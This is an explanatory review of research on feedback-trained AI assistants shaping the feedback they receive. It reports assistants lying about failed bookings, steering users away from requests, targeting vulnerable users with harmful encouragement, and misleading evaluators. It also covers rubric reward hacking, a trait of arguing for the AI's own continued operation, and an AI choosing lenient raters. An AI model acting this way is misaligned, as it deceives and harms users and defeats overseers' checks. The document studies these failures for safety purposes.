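| Advice | Users wonder whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the risks so that more users try it |
| Politics | Users ask questions that reveal their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The method only compares replies that the model happens to produce, and doesn't search for manipulative strategies. But if a slightly more encouraging reply scores higher, the next round starts from a slightly more encouraging model. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

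In the advice setting, the assistant raised its ratings by getting users to try the harmful activity. Users who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, but the effects of training in it weren't limited to it. A model trained only in the advice setting also lied when they tested it on bookings.

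When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, a trained therapy assistant almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often planned to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. This may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its reply, and the instructions pressed the model hard to explain its motives.

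### Singling out vulnerable users

In the first runs, all users gave gameable feedback. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, since nobody could see the error, but many people in therapy would rather hear an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, as few as 2% in one run. The assistant received notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, it encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the others appropriate advice.

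A small calculation shows why training leads there. Suppose independent users rate good advice at 8 and encouragement at 2, while vulnerable users rate good advice at 4 and encouragement at 9. With 98 independent users and two vulnerable ones, the average ratings are

good advice for everyone: (98 × 8 + 2 × 4) / 100 = 7.92

encouragement for everyone: (98 × 2 + 2 × 9) / 100 = 2.14

encouragement for vulnerable users only: (98 × 8 + 2 × 9) / 100 = 8.02.

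Targeting raises the average score by only 0.1. But the model learns from individual conversations, and in conversations with vulnerable users, encouragement always scores higher. The notes let the model learn to encourage these users without changing how it replies to anyone else.

The cue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In another version, half of the users were vulnerable, and the notes on the two groups differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the notes called them gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

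When the notes and opening messages did not indicate a user's type, the model had to infer it from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

The rarer vulnerable users are, the more reliable a cue has to be. With the ratings above, encouragement earns a higher rating on average only if the chance that a user is vulnerable exceeds about 55%. If 2% of all users are vulnerable, a cue must be about 59 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise the chance to that level. The notes in the 2% experiment were that clear. Real users may be harder to tell apart, although an assistant that remembers months of conversation has much more information about them.

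An assistant trained on paid raters' judgements usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't adapt them to one rater's weaknesses.

### Why the benchmark scores barely changed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even the models trained entirely on gameable feedback often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, any difference from the original scores disappeared.

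One reason is that the tests average over all users. If a model behaves harmfully only towards 2% of users, harm would appear in at most 2% of conversations with a representative sample of users. The public tests were even less likely to detect the problem because they didn't include the users or situations that triggered it. One sycophancy test adds a hint such as "I think the answer is…" to quiz questions. In another, the model comments on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems that the user says they like or dislike. In the toxicity test, the model finishes sentences. A model can pass all three tests and still encourage a gambler who trusts it too much.

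A tester can see targeting more clearly by giving the model two copies of a conversation that differ in one detail about the user. Williams and colleagues did this with a user's character traits, and the replies changed from appropriate to harmful. However, the tester has to guess which detail matters, and few would think to vary the user's favourite colour. Developers can also look through the conversations used in training, but outsiders usually can't.

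### Changing the request

The booking assistant avoided bad ratings by lying about the result or by getting users to withdraw the request. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. They told this filter that users couldn't see the tool's output and that hiding an error was deceptive. The filter could stop the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking.

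A false confirmation is easier to detect than a question about whether the user really wants to travel, because it contradicts the tool's log and a filter can catch it. The question may contain no false statement, and some users might find it helpful. Williams and colleagues counted how often the assistant's messages tried to put users off, but did not measure whether the messages changed what users wanted.

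Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour in the other settings, but no version worked best in every setting. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the therapy assistant's harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores might have believed the problem was solved.

### Approval and correctness

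A trusted label is a record of the truth that the assistant's reply can't change, such as a booking log. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used trusted labels to measure how training affects human judgement. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and another to solve programming problems from the APPS benchmark.

The trusted label for each QuALITY question came from several people who read the passage without a time limit. For APPS, a program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, about 34 on average. The human evaluators had only three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

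The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. To keep the questions equally hard, the researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Reward used in training | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Model of general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
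| QuALITY | Model of ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| APPS | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The largest increase on QuALITY was 24.1 percentage points and the increase on APPS was 18.3, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on each answer and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, which were more tangled and harder to read. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

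Comparing approval with a trusted label matters because approval can rise either when a model gives more correct answers or when its wrong answers become more persuasive. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, they approve 40 + 20 = 60. If training raises the number of correct answers to 75, they approve 60 + 10 = 70. They also approve 70 if 50 answers are still correct but training makes the wrong ones persuasive enough that evaluators approve 60% of them, since 40 + 30 = 70. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but trusted labels would show 75 correct answers in the first and 50 in the second.

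The change in evaluators' judgement between the original model and the trained one, when correctness stays the same, measures the model's influence. The gap between approval and correctness doesn't measure it by itself, because evaluators make mistakes about difficult answers even when the model has never learned from ratings.

As described earlier, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how the QuALITY model was trained, and their corrected version became more accurate instead of more misleading. They also report, in ICLR Blogposts, a run with a newer model that deliberately kept the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the original result was fragile. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens (word fragments). That limit could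 itself have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

These faults don't invalidate the evaluators' error rates, because the evaluators saw the full passages and did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the faults undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models, and nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the faults corrected.

### Answers without a trusted label

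Many conversations have nothing like a booking log or a test suite to check the AI's answers against. Nobody can look up whether a user should forgive a friend, or which political opinion is correct. Medical answers can be checked only in part. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that a medical answer has no single correct wording to compare it with, and that clinicians can't review text as fast as AI produces it.

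Developers use AI judges, which are language models that check each answer against a checklist called a rubric. The usual reward is the weighted share of items the judge marks as satisfied. Training doesn't change the judge, but it can teach the model to write answers that the judge grades incorrectly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models check the answers that the training judge had graded, using the same rubrics. They then calculated the share of newly credited rubric items that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training judge had often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or merely mentioned the right topic.

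With a better training judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. But a better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. When the stronger models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred those from the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger conflict in medical consultations. Training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The reward added up the rubric items, so the model could miss the most important decision and make up the points with extra advice. In one answer, the instruction to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters.

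The paper also measures the incentive directly, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. This test shows how large the incentive was, whereas a causal diagram could show only that it was possible.

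Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model. The choice of reward also matters. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a model rewarded for covering rubric items won 10.6% of medical comparisons judged without a rubric, while one trained with a reward for precision won 68.0%.

The physicians' criteria are a weaker check than a trusted label, because another AI judge applied them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the measured loss was smaller when the judge came from the same family as the training judge, probably because the two missed some of the same flaws. Abou Mrad and colleagues review two rubric-training studies, this one and one by Mahmoud and colleagues, and note that neither measured harm to patients. They recommend comparing the old and new versions of a model on cases that developers have never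 used, with assessors who don't know which version wrote which answer.

### Simulated users and real ones

The obvious objection to the experiments by Williams and colleagues is that the researchers built the result into the simulation. They instructed a language model to reward bad behaviour, and an assistant trained on its feedback learned to behave badly. Real therapy users might instead give low ratings to a chatbot that told them to keep gambling.

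The simulation can't show how often this happens in real products, as the objection says. It tests the claim that if some users reward harmful replies and the assistant can recognise those users, ordinary training will teach it to find and exploit them. That result wasn't guaranteed, since the models began with safety training that discouraged it. It was enough for 2% of users to reward harmful replies, so the claim doesn't depend on how most people behave.

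The experiments on agreement and the ratings of Claude conversations suggest that some real people reward such replies. The GPT-4o update suggests that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a deployed assistant more sycophantic.

The most detailed public account of such training comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and gave it different weights alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to the resulting versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

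| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a model of expert raters' preferences, so it isn't a trusted label. Some of its decline may be because training put less weight on helpfulness. Even so, a developer who looked only at the reactions would have chosen the version with the lowest helpfulness score.

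The goodbyes are a clear case of influence on feedback. People tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends, and the model learned to end conversations. In extreme cases, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. But the goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in reactions. In Meta's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so adding about two such messages per hundred would raise reactions by only about 2%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which many users may simply have liked.

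The increase was greatest in role play, relationship support and companionship, where replies are hard to check and a user's dependence on the chatbot could matter most. Han and colleagues didn't measure what users believed or did afterwards, or compare vulnerable users with others. Their experiment confirms that training on real reactions changes a model in unintended ways, but it doesn't show that the model manipulated anyone.

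The statistics are also less certain than they appear, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The 28% increase is probably large enough to remain significant after correcting for this, but the 9.7% increase is only just significant without the correction.

Real feedback is also much sparser. Williams and colleagues' simulated users rated every reply, while Meta's users reacted to about one message in a thousand. Sparse feedback makes it harder for a model to learn what a small group rewards, but a large product can compensate with volume. Meta's training set contained about 100,000 messages with a Love reaction, so if 2% came from vulnerable users, that would be 2,000 examples. The reward model's input also included up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, which gave it some information about who was reacting. Nobody has published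 a test of whether this many examples and this much context are enough to produce targeting.

Developers can get more data by learning from what users write instead of waiting for them to click a feedback button. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback. They trained models on complaints and corrections in logged conversations with ChatGPT, where 12% of conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. The models improved on general benchmarks, but the experiment didn't measure influence on users. The complaints were about another model's replies, so the new models couldn't affect them. A model in a live product could affect the complaints it is trained on, and the booking assistant showed that an assistant can reduce complaints by hiding its failures.

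Directly testing the simulation's claim on real people would be hard to justify, because it might mean letting a chatbot learn to encourage addiction. A company that already trains on user reactions could run a safer test with fictional conversations instead of real users. It could give its models from before and after that training pairs of conversations that differ only in details suggesting the user is vulnerable. If replies to the vulnerable version became more harmful after training while the others stayed the same, the company would have evidence that the trained model targets vulnerable users.

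## Influence through the model's own samples and the choice of raters

A system can also shape its feedback without affecting any rater. Suppose a chatbot's careful answers about running happen to recommend a particular brand of shoe, and its careless answers recommend nothing. Raters choose the careful answers because they are careful. Each choice also counts in favour of recommending the brand, although the raters are honest, don't care about the brand and haven't changed their minds about anything.

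In RLHF, a model can influence the feedback that trains it because it writes the answers that raters compare, and the labels don't record the raters' reasons. Suppose a reward model gives an answer *a* points for care and *b* points for naming a particular brand. If every comparison sets a careful answer that names the brand against a careless one that doesn't, the careful answer always scores *a* + *b* higher, so the labels provide information only about that sum. A reward model with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 predicts the raters' choices exactly as well as one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, but only the second rewards naming the brand.

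### Following one trait through training

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee followed a trait of this kind through each stage of RLHF. Their test model tended to use the word "AI" in its better answers, whether or not it belonged there. The model answered 5,120 prompts four times each, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair.

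In 41.21% of pairs, only the winning answer contained the word, and in 0.12% only the losing answer did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time, so a preference for the word itself doesn't explain the difference. Twenty people also picked the best and worst answers across 993 prompts. In 36.05% of their pairs, only the winning answer contained the word, and in 1.31% only the losing answer did.

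The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings did favour the word, although GPT-4.1 itself preferred answers without it. In new pairs of answers with matched content, the reward model scored the answer containing the word higher 76.9% of the time. Training against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 0.194 to 1.00. The answers also improved, so a developer who tracked only their quality would have judged the training a success.

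The best evidence for the cause comes from test models with a weaker link between the word and quality, or no link. The last column shows how often the word appeared in a single answer, and then in the highest-scoring of 16 answers:

| Link between word and quality | Only the winner has the word | Only the loser has it | Answers with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20%, then 60% |
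| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11%, then 33% |
| None | 5.74% | 9.21% | No increase |

The three models didn't use the word equally often, so the ratio between the second and third columns is a fairer comparison than either column alone. That ratio is about 340 to 1 with a strong link, 34 to 1 with a weak one and 0.6 to 1 with none. The model without the link still used the word, but selecting its best answers didn't make the word more common.

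Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other traits, including promoting Tesla, praising militarism and arguing for the AI's own continued operation. All nine became more common when the reward model picked the best of several answers.

### Why a neutral reward model is not enough

The trait can spread even if the reward model penalizes it. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models from other developers, all of which tended to score matched answers lower if they contained the word. One of them, Skywork-Reward, gave matched answers an average of 7.70 without the word and 3.18 with it. But the test model's own answers averaged −37.4 without the word and −6.34 with it, because those with the word were much better. Picking the highest-scoring answers therefore still made the word more common.

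A theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explains this result. Let g be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the answer's reward, and let β be how hard training pushes towards high rewards. For a given prompt, ideal training changes the share of answers with the trait by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when answers that have it tend to have a higher value of e^(βr). It makes no difference whether they earn that value through the trait or through something that accompanies it.

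Suppose 20% of a model's answers have the trait and score 1, while the others score 0. Training raises that share to 40% with β = 1 and to 83% with β = 3.

A developer can check for this before training by sampling answers from the starting model and comparing the average reward of those with and without the trait. The comparison predicts whether the trait will become more or less common if training is gentle, but it can mislead if training pushes hard. Suppose 20% of answers have the trait. The answers without it all score 1, while 90% of the answers with it score 0 and the other 10% score 5, for an average of 0.5. Gentle training (β = 0.1) lowers the trait's share from 20% to 19%. Harder training (β = 1) raises it from 20% to 59%, because the few answers that score 5 become much more common.

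### Detecting the pattern and reducing it

That check works only for traits the developer has thought of. Hahm and colleagues propose looking for the pattern instead. Their method samples 512 answers to a prompt, represents each as a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and tests whether the answers form two separate clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the test model and two for an ordinary model.

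However, only 44% of the flags were for prompts meant to bring out the trait. The paper gives the false positive rate as 56%, but this appears to be the share of flags that were wrong. Its other figures imply that the method flagged about 17% of the unaffected prompts. An ordinary mixture of good and bad answers can also form two clusters, so someone would still have to read the answers to see what separates the clusters.

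Hahm and colleagues also tested three reward models designed to resist such exploitation. With InfoRM and RRM, the share of answers containing the word rose to at most 0.59 and 0.67, respectively, but the trained models' win rates against the starting model reached only 0.64 and 0.70, where 0.5 means no improvement. With WARM, the win rate exceeded 0.9, but every answer ended up containing the word. Most of the starting model's good answers contained the word, so a reward model that discouraged it also discouraged many of the best answers.

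Collecting new comparisons from the updated model and retraining the reward model had a similar drawback. In the fifth round, the word spread much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly. By then, both answers contained the word in 65% of the pairs, which can't show whether raters care about it.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that more comparisons from the same source don't solve the problem, because the trait and quality are linked in the source itself. They instead add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the trait. Training treats each answer in a tie as the winner half the time, so the model does best by scoring both the same. In the shoe example, this pushes b towards 0. To save effort, they choose the ties that the current model scores most unequally.

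To use ties, the developer has to know the trait and be able to edit it without changing the answer's quality. Ties also don't remove the link between the brand and care in the model's own answers. Even if the brand itself had no effect on the score (b = 0), branded answers would score higher because they are more careful, so the brand could still spread unless the model also wrote careful answers without it.

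### Goblins in ChatGPT

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether this problem arises in ordinary training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that is close to an example. The word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1. The company later traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, almost 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

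In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy style favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same tasks without those words. As the words became more common with the Nerdy instructions, they became more common without those instructions by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

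The developers wanted playfulness but unintentionally also rewarded mentions of goblins. The habit came from a reward for style rather than a set of human comparisons, so the case doesn't show that raters' choices can create a habit like this in a deployed product. But a trait can spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it, as this one did, which makes its origin harder to find.

### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

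In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on its own outputs rarely exaggerates its habits, which makes the goblins in the fine-tuning data an unusual case. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or misanthropy, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the previous model's outputs. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded.

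In the version that used free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. In the chat version, small changes could stop a trait from growing. In one case, the trait grew when 24 examples were used to instil it but fell to almost nothing with 26. Repeating successful runs with new random seeds usually removed the effect. When traits did grow, the text often became less coherent, and one model ended up writing almost only emojis.

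This is compatible with the tracing experiment because imitation doesn't favour some answers over others. A model that imitates a sample in which 20% of answers have a trait should produce the trait in about 20% of its own answers. In the formula by Shapira and colleagues, this is like giving every answer the same reward, which makes the covariance zero. Imperfect copying can then make the trait fade. Training on comparisons, by contrast, favours the winning answers and whatever traits come with them.

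Roe and colleagues did find reliable growth when they used preferences. In each round, they trained the model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. This simulates users who always prefer the newest version, and nobody judged whether the answers were better. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted each round from the original model, and they suggest restarting as a defence.

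Restarting each round from the initial model may not help if higher-quality answers also tend to have the trait. In *Alignment Tampering*, a single round put the word in every answer. The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds, which also started from the initial model.

### Who judges what

Comparisons also depend on who makes them. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, show that whoever assigns raters to items can steer what a model learns, even if every rater is honest. In their example, Alice tends to find health responses unsafe and Bob tends to find political ones unsafe. Suppose the probabilities of an "unsafe" label are:

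| | Health response | Political response |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If Alice judges the political response and Bob the health one, the expected number of "unsafe" labels is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If they swap, it is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Each person judges one response either way, so an audit that only counted judgements per person or per response would find no difference.

Liu and colleagues tested this with existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items. A simulated collector used people's past judgements to predict how they would judge new items, then assigned people to items to make the predicted total as high or as low as possible. Each person's workload and the number of judges per item stayed fixed, as did the demographic mix in the chatbot data. A model then learned to predict the average judgement from an item's content, without knowing who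 had judged it.

Compared with assignments that ignored past judgements, steering upwards raised the model's ratings of new road hazard videos by 3.58 points out of 100, and steering downwards lowered them by 3.46. For chatbot safety, upward steering increased the share of responses that the model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points in one design and by 5 to 9 points in three others.

One of those smaller increases, 6.1 points, has a confidence interval that includes zero. The estimate becomes a decrease of 5.5 points when the baseline is two other unsteered assignments, meaning ones that ignored past judgements. In that design, models trained on different unsteered assignments disagreed on an average of 13% of responses, so a single unsteered assignment is a poor baseline.

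The collector gains nothing by choosing what to assign to a rater who is equally strict about everything, because that person's strictness adds the same amount to the total whatever they rate. Steering works only if people's judgements differ by topic. When Liu and colleagues shuffled which past videos each person's judgements belonged to, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.04 points to about zero. With the real histories and the same number of ratings, making half of the assignments by a rule that ignored judgements reduced the gap to 2.76 points.

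These simulations use recorded judgements and don't show that any company steers its models this way. A collector might also steer a model by accident, for example by sending health questions to the people who worry most about health.

### When the system chooses its raters

In these experiments, the collector is separate from the model that learns. The model doesn't choose its raters and gains nothing from the choice, so the influence is the collector's. A learning system that picks whom to ask would have this influence itself, like the child who chose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

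Standard RLHF doesn't let an agent select its teacher, but *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) found that an agent allowed to do so earned more reward in simulations than one with randomly chosen teachers, because it could make more informative queries. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes several methods of this kind, which commonly score each rater on how reliably they pick the better answer.

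If raters differ only in reliability, asking the most reliable one helps the system learn what they all want. But Alice and Bob disagree about what is unsafe. A system that looks for informative answers might ask both of them about health. A system rewarded for avoiding "unsafe" labels would send health responses to Bob and political ones to Alice, which cuts the expected number of "unsafe" labels from 1.5 to 0.5 without making any response safer.

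## Attributing a rise in feedback, and training without the influenced part

When a new version of an assistant gets higher ratings than the old one, its answers may be better, it may have changed the people who rate them, or both. Statisticians use mediation analysis to divide an effect between a direct route and an indirect route that passes through a mediator. Here the mediator is the user's state of mind, including their tastes, beliefs and standards. A developer who could separate the two routes could also train the system on only the part of the rise that comes from better answers.

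### Direct, indirect and total effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defines each part by imagining that the other route is switched off. Let Y(a, M(b)) be the average rating when system a does the work and users are in the state of mind that system b would have produced. With 0 for the old system and 1 for the new one, the effects are

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

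direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The direct effect is how much the new system's work would raise the rating if users stayed as the old system would have left them. The indirect effect is how much the rating would rise if users got the old system's work but had changed as the new system would have changed them.

For example, suppose the four average ratings are:

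| | Unchanged user | Changed user |
|---|---|---|
| Old system's work | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| New system's work | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The total effect is 1.3, of which 0.4 is direct and 0.5 is indirect. The remaining 0.4 is a joint effect, which appears only when both the work and the user change. For example, the new assistant might give more detailed answers and teach users to appreciate detail, so the users it has changed value its answers more than they would have before.

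An effect can even depend entirely on the direct and indirect paths acting together. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates a protein in the body and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works.

### Who is charged with the joint part?

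The total can be split in two ways, both of which Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, set out:

1.3 = 0.4 for the work + 0.9 for the influence

1.3 = 0.8 for the work + 0.5 for the influence.

Influence therefore accounts for 69% of the rise if the joint part is attributed to influence, and 38% if it is attributed to the work. Both figures are correct. The first is based on the 0.9 points the new system's rating would lose, falling from 4.3 to 3.4, if it stopped influencing its users. The second is based on the 0.5 points the old system's rating would have gained, rising from 3.0 to 3.5, if its users had changed in the same way.

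A common compromise is to divide the joint part equally, which gives 0.6 to the work and 0.7 to the influence. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) get this kind of split in *Why did the distribution change?* by switching the causes one at a time. Each cause's contribution depends on which others have already been switched, so they average it over every possible order. In the example, the work contributes 0.4 if it changes first and 0.8 if it changes second, which averages to 0.6.

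This average is called the Shapley value, after a method for dividing a payoff among people who cooperate. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, causes that always contribute equally get equal shares, a cause that never contributes gets nothing, and, when two payoffs are combined, each cause's share is the sum of its separate shares.

These conditions are reasonable, but they treat work and influence equally. A regulator who considers the influence improper might attribute the whole joint part to it. The equal split is a convention, so a developer who reports it should also report the range from 38% to 69%.

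The method also needs a result for every combination of causes, and each additional cause doubles the number of combinations. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) needed 128 results for seven groups of causes in a medical trial.

### The two missing ratings

An A/B test gives the developer the 3.0 and 4.3 ratings. To get the other two, someone would have to rate one system's work while in the state of mind that the other system would have produced, which is usually impossible to arrange.

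Suppose someone asks about a mortgage, and the new assistant explains it better but also makes them less worried about debt. The 3.4 requires that person to read the new explanation but stay as worried as the old one would have left them. Finding out how worried that is would require showing them the old explanation instead. Robins and colleagues call such a quantity "cross-world" because it depends on what the same person would do under two different treatments.

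A developer could test the same people twice. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers this design for surveys and notes that it requires a strong assumption of no carry-over, meaning that the first task doesn't affect answers to the second. Waiting weeks between interviews makes that assumption more plausible. But the design fails if the AI's influence is lasting, because the influence then carries over to the second test.

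Another option is to ask someone who hasn't talked to the assistant to judge its work. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests a separate evaluator as a possible way to penalise manipulative language. This rating approximates the missing 3.4 only if the evaluator has the same needs and standards the user would have had.

The developer can also try to calculate the missing rating from a measurement of users' states of mind. Suppose a survey finds that 20% of the old system's users trust it, compared with 80% of the new system's users. Trusting users rate the new system 4.6 on average and wary ones rate it 3.1, which gives the observed average of 4.3. With the old system's share of trusting users, the average would be

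0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 3.1 = 3.4.

This assumes that the people the new system won over would have rated it 3.1 if they had stayed wary. If people who stay wary are also harder to please, the true figure is higher than 3.4.

Pearl's general condition is that, among people with the same background characteristics, the rating someone would give in a particular state of mind is independent of the state the old system would have put them in. No experiment can check this directly, because it concerns the same person under both systems. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) notes that researchers can still calculate upper and lower bounds without assuming this condition when the treatment, mediator and outcome each have only two possible values.

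### Splitting the system into parts

The developer can obtain all four ratings if it can separate what changes users from what they rate. Robins and colleagues propose dividing a treatment into components that a future trial could assign separately. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) explains that a trial of the whole treatment shows only two of the four combinations, while a trial that assigns the two components separately shows all four.

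The post-period in the earlier music service example is a trial of this kind. Its two components are the recommender that listeners had for the past three months and the one they have today. Clicks per 100 recommendations were 45 with A throughout, 53 with B only today, 50 with B only in the past and 60 with B throughout. The total effect of 15 is the sum of a direct effect of 8, an indirect effect of 5 and a joint effect of 2. Updated profiles could explain part of the indirect and joint effects.

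This is harder within a single conversation. A developer could assign an answer's content and its reassuring tone separately, and treat the tone as the part that changes the user. But the tone may also raise the rating directly, just because a reassuring answer is pleasant to read.

Systems that act repeatedly raise another problem. An effect is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its size. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on when experiments can identify an effect that runs along only some causal paths. They can't if the action changes something that lies on both a path to be counted and a path to be excluded. (The sentence in which Farquhar and colleagues state the theorem reverses this condition, but their example makes the meaning clear.)

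For instance, an assistant's first reply might lead someone to book a flight. The booking affects their later ratings directly, because they need less help, and indirectly, because it changes what they want from the trip. Measuring only the direct effect would require treating the flight as booked when calculating how much help they need, but as not booked when calculating what they want. No experiment can create both conditions for the same person at once, however many people take part. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that beyond a single step, such effects can be calculated only in a simulation or with further assumptions.

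### AI raters can be run again

A developer can return an AI judge to its original state, which is impossible with a human rater. The developer can therefore run the judge on the old and new answers, each with and without the earlier conversation that might sway it, to get all four ratings. This fails if the answer itself sways the judge, because the developer can't remove the influence without removing the work being rated.

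Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured how much one language model changes another's judgement. They tested seven open-weight models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a text is sarcastic or literal. A judge model labelled each text ten times by itself. It then reconsidered the label ten times after seeing its own earlier answer along with a peer model's opposite label and explanation.

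The shift towards a label is the judge's probability of choosing it after the peer argues for it, minus the probability when the judge is alone. Suppose a judge calls a text sarcastic in two of ten runs alone, and in nine of ten after a peer argues for that label. The shift is 0.7. If arguments for "literal" raise that label from eight runs to ten, the shift is 0.2. The text's influence score is the sum of the two shifts, 0.9. A score of 0 means the peer has no influence, and 1 means the judge always switches to the peer's label. Laustsen and colleagues recorded shifts away from the peer's label separately, as backfiring.

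Most influence scores were above 0.5, and they varied more between judges than between peers. When Google's Gemma 27B judged sarcasm without a peer, it almost always gave a text the same label, yet its average influence score on that task was 0.89. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge with consistent ratings is hard to influence. When the peer agreed with the judge, the judge almost never changed its label, which suggests that the request to reconsider doesn't explain the shifts.

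The scores depended on what else was in the judge's prompt. When Llama 70B argued with Qwen 72B about sarcasm, Qwen's influence score was 0.13 if the prompt included its own earlier answer and 0.76 if it didn't. A developer should therefore test a judge with the same context it has during training.

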